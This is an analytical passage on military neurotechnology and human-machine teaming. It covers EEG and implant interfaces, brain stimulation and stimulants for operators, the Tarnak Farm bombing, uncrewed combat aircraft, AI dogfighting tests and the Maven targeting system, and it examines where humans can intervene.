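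The camera and algorithms alone raised 810 false alarms an hour. Adding the person in the cap cut false alarms to five an hour, out of 2,304 events, and the system recognised 91% of targets. Also adding a commercial radar raised detection to 100%.

DARPA described these as field tests in the Arizona desert, Hawaii and California. MIT Technology Review's *Sentry System Combines a Human Brain with Computer Vision* (2012) describes a more modest test, in which a participant reviewed footage from military test sites. It also reports that false alarms fell from 35% to 0.2%. These percentages express the same results as a share of all 2,304 events.

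The improvement is large, but it doesn't show how much the EEG contributed, because DARPA compared algorithms alone with algorithms plus a person in an EEG cap. Most of the improvement may have come from adding the person. An operator with an hour to review 2,304 events has about a second and a half for each, which is long enough to look at a picture and press a button. Testing an operator who had only a button would have isolated the EEG's contribution. The cap's clearest advantage was probably comfort, since at ten images a second the operator could review an hour's events in under four minutes without pressing anything.

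The test used algorithms developed just before deep learning transformed image recognition. A current detector would presumably mistake far fewer branches for soldiers, leaving fewer false alarms to filter out with the EEG cap. DARPA said it was passing the technology to the Army's Night Vision Lab.

### When targets are rare

A detector that classifies most images correctly can still be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose that 1 image in 100 contains a target, and that a detector flags 90% of images with a target and 5% of images without one. In 10,000 images, it would flag 90 of the 100 with targets and 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 585 alerts, about 15%, would be correct.

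In general, if h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and r the share of images with a target, the proportion of correct alerts is

hr / [hr + f(1 − r)].

When r is very small, f matters much more than h. Raising the hit rate in the example to 100% would make only about 17% of alerts correct. To make 90% of alerts correct, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

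DARPA's system came close to that level, but its reliability would still have depended on the number of real threats, which its announcement doesn't give. If 1% of the 2,304 events had been threats, the system would have caught about 21 threats and raised five false alarms an hour, so four alerts in five would have been correct. With two threats an hour, which is still more than in most sentry duty, nearly three-quarters of its alerts would have been false.

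Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alert triggers. The detector in the first example is very useful if each alert sends the image to an analyst, who then has 585 images to review instead of 10,000, with 90 of the 100 targets among them. If each alert fires the gun, as in Koecke's reactive design, it also shoots at 495 things that are not targets.

Showing the operator the 585 flagged images again would make the alerts more reliable. If the errors were independent, 81 targets and about 25 false alarms would remain, so roughly three-quarters of the alerts would be right. In practice the errors would not be fully independent, because a rock that looks like a crouching man the first time will probably look like one the second time. Each extra look also takes some of the time that the interface was supposed to save.

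### Measuring speed in bits

Researchers often combine speed and accuracy in a single information rate. If a user chooses among N options and the decoder gets the choice right with probability P, each selection conveys B bits:

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

The first term is the information a perfect selection would convey, and the other two reduce it to allow for errors. With four commands and 90% accuracy, the sum is 2 − 0.14 − 0.49, or about 1.37 bits per selection. At 20 selections a minute, that is about 27 bits a minute, or just under half a bit a second. At 25% accuracy, which guessing would achieve, the sum is zero.

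The formula assumes that the user needs every option equally often and that every mistake is equally likely. It also ignores the consequences of a mistake. The interface in the example issues an average of two wrong commands a minute. A keyboard with 36 options scores 2.75 bits per selection, twice as much as that interface, even though only 70% of its selections are correct. That error rate could be acceptable for someone typing a message, who can go back and correct it, but it would be far too high for choosing a weapon.

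### The brain against the hand

The recent figures come from different tests. *Рекорд мозга* ("Brain record"; Antipov, 2026) and *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (Tesla North, 2026) report Neuralink results. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) collects text-entry rates for several methods, including wristbands that read the electrical activity of muscles.

| Method | Bits per second | Source |
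|---|---|---|
| Neuralink implant, best participant | 11.32 | Antipov |
| Muscle-reading wristband | 8–12 | *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* |
| Mouse, able-bodied user | 8–10 | Tesla North |
| Newer EEG headsets with AI decoding | 3–4 | *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* |
| Implant in the speech area, moving a cursor | 2.90 | Card and colleagues |
| Implant decoding finger movements | 2.60 | Willsey and colleagues |
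| Typical external recording | about 1 | *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* |

The best implant user can now select targets on a screen as fast as someone with a mouse, which disproves the old assumption that a brain interface must be slower than a hand. This is a remarkable result for a person who cannot move their hands, but an army has much less reason to operate on a healthy soldier, who can already use a mouse or a wristband that does about as well.

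Small changes in the task can reverse which performs better, a brain-controlled cursor or an eye tracker. Card and colleagues had their participant select squares on a screen with his brain-controlled cursor and then with an eye tracker. On a grid of 196 small squares, the cursor was faster, at 2.90 bits per second compared with 0.80 for the eye tracker. With 36 larger squares, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.59 compared with 1.67.

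Flying gives a more direct comparison with ordinary controls. Willsey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people steered a quadcopter through 3.1 rings in four minutes by EEG and 12.0 with a keyboard. Their own volunteer, who had a brain implant, got through or around 18 rings in under three minutes at his best. When the rings appeared at random, he flew through 28 in ten minutes. He clearly did better with the implant than people did with an EEG cap, but the courses were different, so his results don't show that the implant beats the keyboard.

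The decoder seems less accurate in daily life than in formal tests. When the man with ALS repeated sentences from a screen, it got more than 99% of his words right. In his own conversations, he judged 53% of the sentences completely correct at first, and 92% at least mostly correct after any corrections he made. In the formal tests, he reached about 31 words a minute when he tried to speak aloud and about 50 when he only mouthed the words, but mouthing lowered accuracy to 96.5%. Some errors came out as fluent English because the language model always produces words. One sentence that he marked as wrong included the phrase "premium waters for the anna doll". A colleague listening by radio would find it much harder to catch a misreading that made sense.

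A system with a high information rate can still have a long delay. In the speech system, words appear 160 to 240 milliseconds after the brain activity behind them, mainly because the software smooths the signal over time. The neural network usually takes less than a millisecond. Less smoothing would make the system faster but noisier. The target in DARPA's N3 programme was 50 milliseconds for reading and writing together.

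An interface bypasses nerves and muscles that are already fast. A nerve signal takes around 20 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the hand, and a finger already on a button needs some tens of milliseconds more to press it. Gielas hopes to save "milliseconds or even seconds". Saving milliseconds is therefore plausible, but saving seconds would require something else, such as a machine that acts before the operator has finished deciding or AI that completes a partial command.

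More electrodes will improve the signal, but with diminishing returns. Willsey and colleagues found that signal quality rose with the number of electrodes raised to a power between 0.34 and 0.43, so doubling the quality would take five to eight times as many electrodes. Smaller increases can still make a big practical difference. The researchers note that in speech decoding, going from 128 to 256 electrodes cut the share of wrong words from about 24% to below 10%.

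Jiang argues that once implants are good enough, the person using them limits the speed of commands. He draws on a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people type, move, perceive and remember at roughly 10 bits a second, counting only the information that changes the outcome of the task. Jiang acknowledges that nobody has measured whether people form intentions faster than they act on them. But if he is right, bigger implants will make commands cleaner and more reliable without making people form intentions much faster. Figures such as the 200 bits a second that the company Paradromics reports for its implant in *Think Fast* would then describe the capacity of the hardware rather than the rate at which a person could use it.

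### Drift, movement and differences between people

A decoder may work less well within days, because the signals from individual neurons shift and grow noisier and no longer quite match the patterns it learned. The user then has to recalibrate it by performing a set of known tasks. The man with ALS at first spent about 17 minutes a day calibrating his cursor. A better decoder cut this to nine minutes, and he had basic control in less than one. Connecting the equipment took his carers about another 20 minutes each day.

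This problem is shrinking. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain recordings to find patterns that stay stable while individual signals change. Antipov reports that some decoders then lasted for weeks instead of days, and that some users needed about ten minutes of calibration a week, down from ten minutes a day. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* takes a similar approach with 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans, and its decoder is more robust to several kinds of signal shift.

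Implanted electrodes also last longer than the "several years at most" that McLoughlin and Probasco expected in 2016. The volunteer who flew the quadcopter received his implant that year and was still using it about seven years later. In *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*, Hahn (2026) reports that most of the arrays in 14 people kept picking up intended movements, for up to 7.3 years.

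Movement is a harder problem for external devices, and soldiers move a lot. A blink can produce a voltage ten times the size of a P300, and clenching the jaw or turning the head adds more interference. In the validation study of the portable EEG device, people sat half a metre from a screen, stared at a cross and tried not to blink. Wireless caps remove the interference from swinging cables, but Edelman and colleagues warn that walking and head movements still distort the recording, and that researchers need to characterise these distortions better. An EEG interface is therefore more plausible at a desk or in a drone operator's chair than on patrol.

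Brain signals also differ from person to person. Commenting on DARPA's threat-warning system in MIT Technology Review, the computer scientist Devi Parikh cautioned that the P300 might vary enough to require training or personalised processing for each user. *A Flash Group Creation Algorithm for P300 Brain–Computer Interface Integration* states that P300 spellers normally rely on a decoder calibrated to one person. The most impressive implant results come from single volunteers who practised for months or years and badly wanted the device to work. Results vary even for one person, and Card and colleagues found that fatigue was one factor in how accurately their system decoded a sentence. An interface may therefore become less accurate at the end of a long shift, when its user is also more likely to overlook a mistake. If that user is wounded, a colleague would have to calibrate the decoder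 before taking over, a delay that a joystick would not involve.

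## Stimulation, drugs and monitoring of the operator

Soldiers who operate machines are often short of sleep, frightened or overloaded. Armed forces try to help by stimulating the nervous system, giving pilots drugs, and tracking an operator's mental state so that software can assist when needed. Pilots have taken stimulants on operations since the Second World War. The stimulation devices are still in laboratory trials, and brain monitoring is in early tests. For all three, it matters whether the people tested were tired, because restoring an exhausted pilot's normal performance is different from improving a rested pilot's performance beyond normal.

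### Weak currents through the scalp

In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a device passes about two thousandths of an ampere between two electrodes, at least one of them on the scalp. The current is too weak to make neurons fire. In theory, neurons under the positive electrode (the anode) respond more readily to other signals, and those under the negative one (the cathode) less readily. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Neuroenhancement in Military Personnel* (2024), a review by researchers from five countries, notes that only about a quarter of the current reaches the brain.

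In *Limitations associated with transcranial direct current stimulation for enhancement*, Duffy, Feltman and colleagues (2024) tested 27 American soldiers, using a wrist monitor to confirm that each had slept for at least six hours. Each soldier had three sessions in random order: one with the anode over the left side of the forehead, one with the cathode there, and a sham session in which the current soon stopped. Neither the soldiers nor the researchers running the tests knew which session was which. Only 12 soldiers correctly identified the sham session, so the sham was convincing.

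| Average result (men / women) | Sham | Anode on scalp | Cathode on scalp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits recalled in order | 6.42 / 6.29 | 6.33 / 6.57 | 5.50 / 6.21 |
| Reaction time, fast vigilance test (ms) | 484 / 511 | 473 / 520 | 487 / 507 |
| Reaction time, matching digits to symbols (ms) | 1,238 / 1,217 | 1,187 / 1,199 | 1,239 / 1,166 |

The researchers report that either kind of stimulation made the soldiers faster and more accurate at matching digits to symbols. They call the effects large because session type accounted for about 15% of the variation not explained by other factors. The gains look modest in milliseconds. Anodal stimulation made men about 12 milliseconds, or 2%, faster on the vigilance test, but made women slightly slower. Men remembered almost one digit fewer with cathodal stimulation.

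Some of these findings may be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons and chose a correction that tolerates a false-discovery rate of 25%. They also report in their abstract that anodal stimulation improved women's ability to pick out targets, but in their table the women's score was lower with anodal stimulation (3.03) than in the sham session (3.49).

The wider evidence is just as mixed. The NATO Science and Technology Organization review describes a double-blind study of 120 people in which tDCS improved cognitive control. Several meta-analyses found that it helps working memory, but another found no evidence that it does. The review judged the results too inconsistent to justify using tDCS outside research in the near term. It also found that people who start with poor scores tend to gain most, while strong performers sometimes get worse. In one experiment, stimulation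 helped novice jazz pianists and hindered experts. Air force pilots are already experts, so they may benefit little or even perform worse.

Tired people may benefit more from stimulation. *Impact of neuromodulation on excessive daytime sleepiness* describes a sham-controlled study of 23 sleep-deprived people in which tDCS prevented a drop in vigilance, although their own ratings of sleepiness did not improve significantly. In a pilot study that kept people awake for at least 30 hours, the seven who received the current felt less drowsy than the eight who received a sham. These samples are small, but the aim is more realistic because the current only has to restore an ability the person had when rested.

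*Non-invasive brain stimulation and neuroenhancement* reports that in 2002 DARPA began funding magnetic stimulation as a way to counter the effects of sleep loss, and that a group at Columbia University used it to reduce the damage to working memory. But the equipment is hard to move and needs trained staff, and the stimulation affects the brain for about an hour at most.

McIntire, McKinley and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Anodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on Sleep Time*, note that a single session of tDCS can raise arousal for up to 24 hours. This would help during a night watch but might disrupt the sleep the operator needs afterwards, so the researchers monitored the sleep of 36 service members.

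### Faster learning through the nerves

DARPA's Targeted Neuroplasticity Training programme tried to speed up learning by stimulating nerves outside the brain. The vagus nerve has a branch in the outer ear, and the trigeminal nerve has branches in the face and scalp. Both connect to an area of the brainstem that releases norepinephrine, a chemical that raises alertness and seems to help the brain strengthen the connections it is using. The idea is to stimulate the nerve just as a trainee hears a new word or fires a good shot, so that the trainee retains the word or skill. The NATO Science and Technology Organization lists memory, threat detection and marksmanship among the skills the programme examined.

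In a controlled experiment with DARPA funding, reported in 2020, Fernando Llanos and colleagues taught 36 English speakers to distinguish the tones of Mandarin. People who received imperceptible stimulation at the ear paired with the easier tones classified tones about 13% better than a control group. Stimulation paired with the harder tones did not help. Each group had only about a dozen people.

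Other researchers have reported benefits for motor learning and for remembering the order of words. But the NATO reviewers warn that this field has the same replication problems as scalp stimulation, and they rate the evidence of cognitive improvement as modest. Even if the method works, it would mostly help with training. A drone operator who learned faster would know more at the start of a mission, but the delay between a decision and the machine's response would not be any shorter.

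Military researchers are also trying nerve stimulation on tired people. In *Effects of cervical transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation (ctVNS) on military cognitive performance*, Bottenheft, Fonken and colleagues (2025) gave sleep-deprived participants two doses of two minutes each at the neck and tested them on tasks that included close-quarters combat in virtual reality. *The effect of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation on vigilance, cognition*, a study of stimulation at the ear during a military exercise, describes existing evidence of benefits for healthy, sleep-deprived people as scarce.

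### Stimulants

Amphetamines make neurons release more dopamine and norepinephrine. Modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, keeps people awake mainly by slowing the removal of dopamine. Both drugs reduce sleepiness but do not replace sleep.

British, American and German aircrews took amphetamine or methamphetamine in the Second World War. The US Air Force's bomber command began using stimulants in 1960 and its fighter command in 1962, according to GulfLINK's *Use of Stimulant/Sedative Medications* (1996). Fighter crews first tried 5 milligrams of Dexedrine, an amphetamine, on the ground. They also tried a sedative, because a pilot who takes a "go pill" to stay awake may need a "no-go pill" to sleep. The document mentions no reported problems in three decades of use but adds that nobody had formally collected data, so harm could easily have gone unrecorded.

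Without the drug, pilots would often be flying dangerously tired. Major David Caskey, who flew F-15s, recalled that an entire flight once diverted to England because some pilots could not stay awake on the way to Germany.

Research has concentrated on fatigued operators. Caldwell (2003), in *Short-Term Fatigue Management*, analysed studies of dextroamphetamine, the drug in Dexedrine, and modafinil in sleep-deprived aviators. *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* cites a 2008 report for the US Army that found the two types of drug statistically similar at reducing mental decline from fatigue on long missions. These findings concern restoring performance lost to fatigue. Whether stimulants such as methylphenidate improve the work of healthy students is still in dispute, according to the same article.

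### Alertness and judgement

A wide-awake operator can still make a bad decision to fire. Tests of reaction time and memory are poor measures of whether someone takes unnecessary risks or recognises when evidence is weak.

In the 1990s, the Canadian defence researchers Joseph Baranski and Ross Pigeau tested how stimulants affect people's judgement of their own performance. They kept 41 military volunteers awake for 64 hours and gave them modafinil, dextroamphetamine or a placebo on three occasions. The volunteers solved perceptual and arithmetic problems and stated how confident they were in each answer. Those on modafinil overestimated how well they were doing, especially two to four hours after a dose, while those on dextroamphetamine judged themselves about as well as the placebo group did. Two drugs that fight fatigue equally well may therefore affect self-assessment differently. Overconfidence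 is particularly dangerous in an operator who must decide whether to ask for a second opinion.

Duffy and colleagues report that transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) with the anode on the scalp increased risk-taking, but the evidence is weak. About an hour after stimulation, they gave soldiers five choices between a smaller sum of imaginary money now and a larger one later. These choices measure impatience more than appetite for risk. In the usual formula, a sum A due after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD) today, and a more impatient person has a higher k.

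The average k of the 11 men in the analysis rose from 0.016 in the sham session to 0.084 with anodal stimulation, while the average of the 11 women fell slightly. The men's standard deviation with anodal stimulation was 0.243, nearly three times their average. Since k can't be negative, those figures are possible only if one man scored above 0.7 and the other ten averaged about 0.02 or less, close to the sham result. The rise therefore came almost entirely from one soldier. An earlier experiment that the researchers cite also suggests the opposite effect, since people in it focused on large immediate rewards when they received cathodal stimulation.

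The effects of reducing fear are harder to assess. The NATO Science and Technology Organization describes a study in which trigeminal stimulation reduced anxiety and the body's response to stress, without affecting scores on three standard tests of mental control. A calmer operator might be less likely to shoot in panic. But fear also makes people hesitate before doing something irreversible, and none of the three tests measures that hesitation.

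In another experiment in the review, people slowed down more after a mistake when they received vagus nerve stimulation. An army that wants speed might count this as a failure, but slowing down after a mistake could prevent a second one.

Improving one ability may harm another. US Army researchers sent a weak alternating current through volunteers' heads while putting them under stress. The volunteers did better at recognising things they had seen before and worse at perceptual decisions. Some neuroscientists think such trade-offs are common because brain regions compete for limited energy. The NATO reviewers imagine a stimulated soldier who switches attention easily between the radio and a crowd of civilians but takes longer to notice that someone has drawn a weapon. Researchers who tested only attention switching would conclude that stimulation had enhanced the soldier's performance.

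### The bombing at Tarnak Farm

On the night of 17 April 2002, an American F-16 pilot returning from a long patrol over Afghanistan dropped a 500-pound laser-guided bomb on Canadian soldiers training on a range at Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar, killing four and injuring eight. He and the pilot of a second F-16 had seen the soldiers' gunfire. He took it for an attack on the aircraft and invoked self-defence. Both pilots had been taking Dexedrine, a stimulant known as a "go pill", and the case made the use of such drugs a public controversy.

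The Canadian Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry (2002) called the pilots' actions the primary cause of the incident. It found that they had not followed published procedures or the expected way of reacting to a threat, and that they had acted against their commander's direction. The weapons on the range posed no danger to aircraft at the pilots' altitude.

The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Detailed Findings* trace the attack to a failure of perception. The pilot mistook an infantry section for an anti-aircraft weapon, and his expectations seem to have played a significant part. He then failed to mark the position properly, so he couldn't send its coordinates to controllers who might have recognised the firing range. His squadron's planners had filtered out information about airspace control that might have prevented the attack. The crew of the radar aircraft overhead did not know about the range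 either.

Neither the board's published summary nor its findings on the circumstances mention amphetamine, though parts of the released text are blank. The board therefore neither blamed nor cleared the drug publicly. According to DVIDS's *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*, a separate coalition investigation, led jointly by American and Canadian generals, also blamed the pilots.

Amphetamine might have made the pilot hastier, or it might have made him more careful than he would have been without it, since he would probably have been tired after a long patrol. A single case is not enough to separate these effects. The inquiry identified failures that would have been dangerous whatever the pilots had taken, above all the missing information about the range. The bombing led to investigations because the victims were allies, but it could have started an accidental escalation if they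 had belonged to a rival power.

### When software decides that the operator is overloaded

Another approach, adaptive automation, changes the operator's work instead of the operator's brain. Sensors, which may include a passive BCI, estimate the operator's workload, and software takes over some tasks when the operator seems overloaded. Kamienski mentions that the company Aptima is developing a helmet system that uses AI to monitor helicopter pilots' cognitive states.

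Suppose that one person supervises four reconnaissance drones. A cycle could work like this:

1. Before the shift, the operator does easy and difficult tasks while sensors record brain activity, heart rate and pupil size. The software learns how the two conditions differ for this person.
2. During the mission, it estimates every few seconds how likely it is that the operator is overloaded.
3. The estimate stays above 80% for ten seconds. The software takes over route planning for two drones and displays a message.
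4. The operator concentrates on the remaining work, and the estimate falls.
5. Once it has stayed below 40% for a minute, the software offers the two routes back.

The thresholds are set apart, at 80% and 40%, to keep the software from repeatedly passing the drones back and forth. Taking tasks away lowers the operator's workload, so with a single threshold the software would return them almost at once and overload the operator again.

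The estimate can be wrong in either direction. An operator who is hot or frightened may be coping well but have the racing heart that the software associates with overload. The software then takes away a task that was under control, and the operator loses track of two drones and has to catch up later. Conversely, when an overwhelmed operator stops trying to follow everything, the signals settle down. The software classifies this as spare capacity and assigns more work. The NATO Science and Technology Organization points out that brain activity and performance vary within a day and between days, so a calibration from the morning may be inaccurate by the evening.

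When overload is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as they do in searches for rare targets. If an operator is overloaded for 18 minutes of a six-hour watch, a monitor that catches 80% of those minutes and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would step in correctly for about 14 minutes and wrongly for about 34.

The consequences depend on which tasks move to the machine. If the software takes over navigation and fuel, the operator has more time to examine a possible target. If it takes over target identification, the operator checks less in the busiest minutes, when events are most likely to be unusual. Monitoring also leaves a record of what a commander could have known about an operator's exhaustion, which might matter in a later investigation. But the pilots at Tarnak Farm had not been briefed about the firing range, and a workload monitor could not have supplied that information.

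Operators can also use the readings themselves. The NATO review describes an experiment with DARPA and Army funding in which people received live EEG feedback on their arousal while doing a stressful task. They stayed calmer and performed better than people who received false feedback. In this use, a wrong reading would mislead the operator but would not reassign any tasks.

Some researchers want to connect the monitor to a stimulator, so that the device detects a mental state and corrects it automatically. If the device misjudged that state, it would stimulate the brain in the wrong way. For example, if it mistook a drowsy operator for a tense one, it could apply calming stimulation to someone who was struggling to stay awake.

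### Refusing and stopping

Volunteers in military trials must give informed consent, and *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* explains that the rules include special protections for service members. Refusing is harder once a drug or device becomes part of the job. The NATO Science and Technology Organization warns that military life already limits personal autonomy and that a desire to conform and excel adds to the pressure. Around the time of the Tarnak Farm bombing, the Air Force's consent form for Dexedrine said that taking the drug was voluntary, but that a commander could declare a pilot who declined it unfit for a given mission.

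Stopping a drug or stimulation partway through a mission is a separate problem. A pilot who feels overconfident or agitated can skip the next pill, but the last one keeps working for hours. An operator can take off a stimulation headset at once, although its effects may linger. Kamienski points out that people can usually feel caffeine or a stimulant drug, whereas they may not notice the effects of a device that monitors and adjusts the brain. A soldier can agree to wear such a device and still not know when it is influencing a decision. The device would need an indicator that shows when it is stimulating, or the operator would have little reason to use its off switch.

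## How soldiers and AI systems divide the work today

Soldiers already work with AI systems through screens, radios and ordinary cockpit controls, with no sensors on their heads. Most of the real evidence about human-machine teaming comes from these arrangements. American forces have used the Maven system in war to find and process targets, but uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters have only reached flight tests and early production.

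### The fighter pilot and the uncrewed wingman

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force wants to send into combat with its fighters. General Atomics makes the FQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril makes the FQ-44A Fury. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded contracts for the aircraft and for the software that will fly their missions (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). By the end of July the first Fury built in Ohio had left the production line (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). The Air Force wants at least 500 of these first models by 2032.

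Fighters flew alongside both types in the summer of 2026 without controlling them. Early in October, the pilot of an F-22 fighter took control of a YFQ-44A for the first time. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives" and the drone's software carried them out, flying the manoeuvres and performing simulated combat tasks. Unlike Nathan Copeland, who used his brain implant to steer aircraft through hoops in DARPA's simulator, the F-22 pilot did not steer the drone.

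The YFQ-42A fired its first weapon, a radar-guided AIM-120, nearly six months after its competitor's first shot (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). The missile flew at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). In earlier flights with inert weapons, the Air Force had checked that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely.

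A combat mission that combined these pieces might run as follows:

| Step | What the machine does | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Stores the route, the permitted area and the safety rules | Planners set the limits before take-off |
| Directive | Turns an order such as "search this area" into a flight path | The pilot chooses the order and can replace it |
| Flight | Steers, keeps clear of other aircraft and adapts to changes | The pilot can redirect it while the data link works |
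| Detection | Finds an aircraft with its sensors and reports its position | The pilot can compare the report with other information and reject it |
| Attack | Releases a missile on command | The pilot can withhold the command |
| After release | The missile steers itself on the last part of its flight | The pilot has little or no chance to stop it |

The pilot's strongest control over the use of force is in the fifth row, but the aircraft itself does not require that control. If, before take-off, commanders authorised attacks on any hostile aircraft in a given area, the drone would need no command from the pilot to shoot. The aircraft and missile would be the same, but the human would be on the loop rather than in it, or out of the loop if the data link failed. Counting CCAs is therefore a poor way to measure how much autonomy an air force has given its weapons.

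### AI-flown fighters with a pilot aboard

Much of the Air Force's confidence in such software comes from a DARPA programme called Air Combat Evolution. In August 2020, according to DARPA, the programme held a tournament of AI agents flying simulated F-16s, and the winner then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The agent won all five rounds, but The Washington Times (2024) notes that it had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, so it could make passes in the simulator that no commander would allow in the air.

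The programme then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023 the AI flew the aircraft against an F-16 with a human pilot, first defensively, then offensively, and finally nose to nose. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could disconnect the AI, but never had to during the dogfights.

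That is good evidence that the AI could manoeuvre hard without breaking its safety limits, but weaker evidence that a person could have intervened in time if something had gone wrong. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who saw the AI drifting towards a rule violation could switch it off in time, but one who noticed a fault at the closest point could have done very little and would have had to rely on the software's own collision avoidance.

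The Pentagon did not disclose who won. A few months earlier, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said that the AI routinely won in the way DARPA had set up its tests. Because of the AI's speed, he concluded, "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, 2024). Kendall accepted human supervision but thought a supervisor who tried to intervene would lose too.

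Kendall compared a pilot's reaction time of a few tenths of a second with a microsecond for the AI. An aircraft cannot turn in a microsecond, so the AI's usable advantage is closer to the few tenths of a second that the pilot would have lost. That matters a great deal in a dogfight but much less in combat beyond visual range, where pilots spend minutes manoeuvring and identifying other aircraft, and the quality of the decision matters more. James Valpiani, who ran DARPA's follow-on programme until July 2026, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in real warfare and how far anyone could trust it there.

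Testing has since spread beyond the single X-62A. DARPA (2026) describes an ordinary F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The agency plans to use a group of these jets to prepare pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used live infrared sensor data to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that testers in a parallel programme tried safety rules that stop an aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. Such rules let the aircraft apply people's earlier judgements at machine speed, but only in situations that somebody foresaw.

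### Maven, from image to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The first software picked out vehicles, buildings and people. It has grown into a decision-support system, supplied mainly by the American company Palantir, that brings much of the work of targeting onto one screen. A target passes through it roughly like this:

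1. The system puts satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and other reports on a shared map. People decide where to point most of the sensors.
2. Image-recognition software marks objects that look like military equipment. An analyst can accept, correct or discard each mark.
3. The analyst nominates an object as a target. The system opens a file on it, which staff pass from one stage to the next.
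4. Staff check what the object is, whether civilians are nearby and whether it is on a list of protected sites. Legal advisers may review the file. Anyone here can send it back.
5. The software suggests which aircraft or artillery unit could strike, and with what. An officer can pick another option.
6. A commander approves the strike, and the order goes to the unit. A pilot or gun crew who sees something wrong may still be able to stop.
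7. New images help the staff to judge the damage and decide whether to strike again.

Maven therefore gives people far more chances to intervene than a dogfight does, most of them before anyone is under fire. It saves time mainly by sorting data and moving files. Its users and their commanders decide how carefully to use the remaining time.

Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Manson, 2024) reports that a targeting officer in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. The average time per target fell from two minutes to 45 seconds. Some of the time saved was surely clerical work, but the officer used all of it to approve more targets. The Corps' algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for people, and less than 30% of the time in snow. Detectors have presumably improved since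 then, but at the time people were checking a machine that was less accurate than they were, which is a strong reason not to rush the check.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco's study of the same corps from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could roughly match the output of the cell of more than 2,000 that the United States used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from exercises and doesn't measure how many of the targets were right.

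The largest reported use came in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Staff could still have checked the targets, because many people worked in parallel and target lists are usually prepared long before a campaign opens. At the rates in Bloomberg's article, one officer would need about 12 hours to sign off on 1,000 targets with Maven and 33 hours without it, so a handful of officers could have finished within a day either way. The total therefore does not show whether the targets were reviewed carefully or hardly at all. The number of proposed targets that the staff rejected would be much more informative.

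Extra time at the last step also helps only if the approver has new information to check. Press reports citing US officials attribute a strike in that war that hit a school in Minab partly to outdated intelligence, and rereading the same file would not show that an entry was outdated. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude during the war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web. That decision is step 6, but it may depend on what software and people left out in steps 2 to 5.

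### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) proposed it as a measure of human-robot teams in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can work usefully before it needs attention again. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it. While the first machine works alone, the operator can attend to others, so

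fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If each drone can be left alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 10, an operator can serve six other drones before returning to the first. Counting the first, the operator can manage seven. If a better interface halves the interaction to 5 seconds, the total rises to 13.

An interaction includes thinking as well as operating the controls. Suppose the original 10 seconds consisted of 4 seconds of thought and 6 of finding menus and entering commands, and the new interface cuts those 6 seconds to 1. The operator's commander can spend the gain in two ways:

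| Arrangement | Machines | Thought per decision | Decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old interface | 7 | 4 seconds | 360 |
| New interface, more machines | 13 | 4 seconds | 720 |
| New interface, more thought | 7 | 9 seconds | 360 |

Both uses fill the operator's whole hour. In the second row, the operator makes twice as many decisions, with no more thought for each than before. If the operator still gets one decision in a hundred wrong, mistakes rise from 3.6 an hour to 7.2, even though the interface works perfectly. The use in the third row might reduce mistakes, but it adds no drones, so it would be much harder to defend in a budget request.

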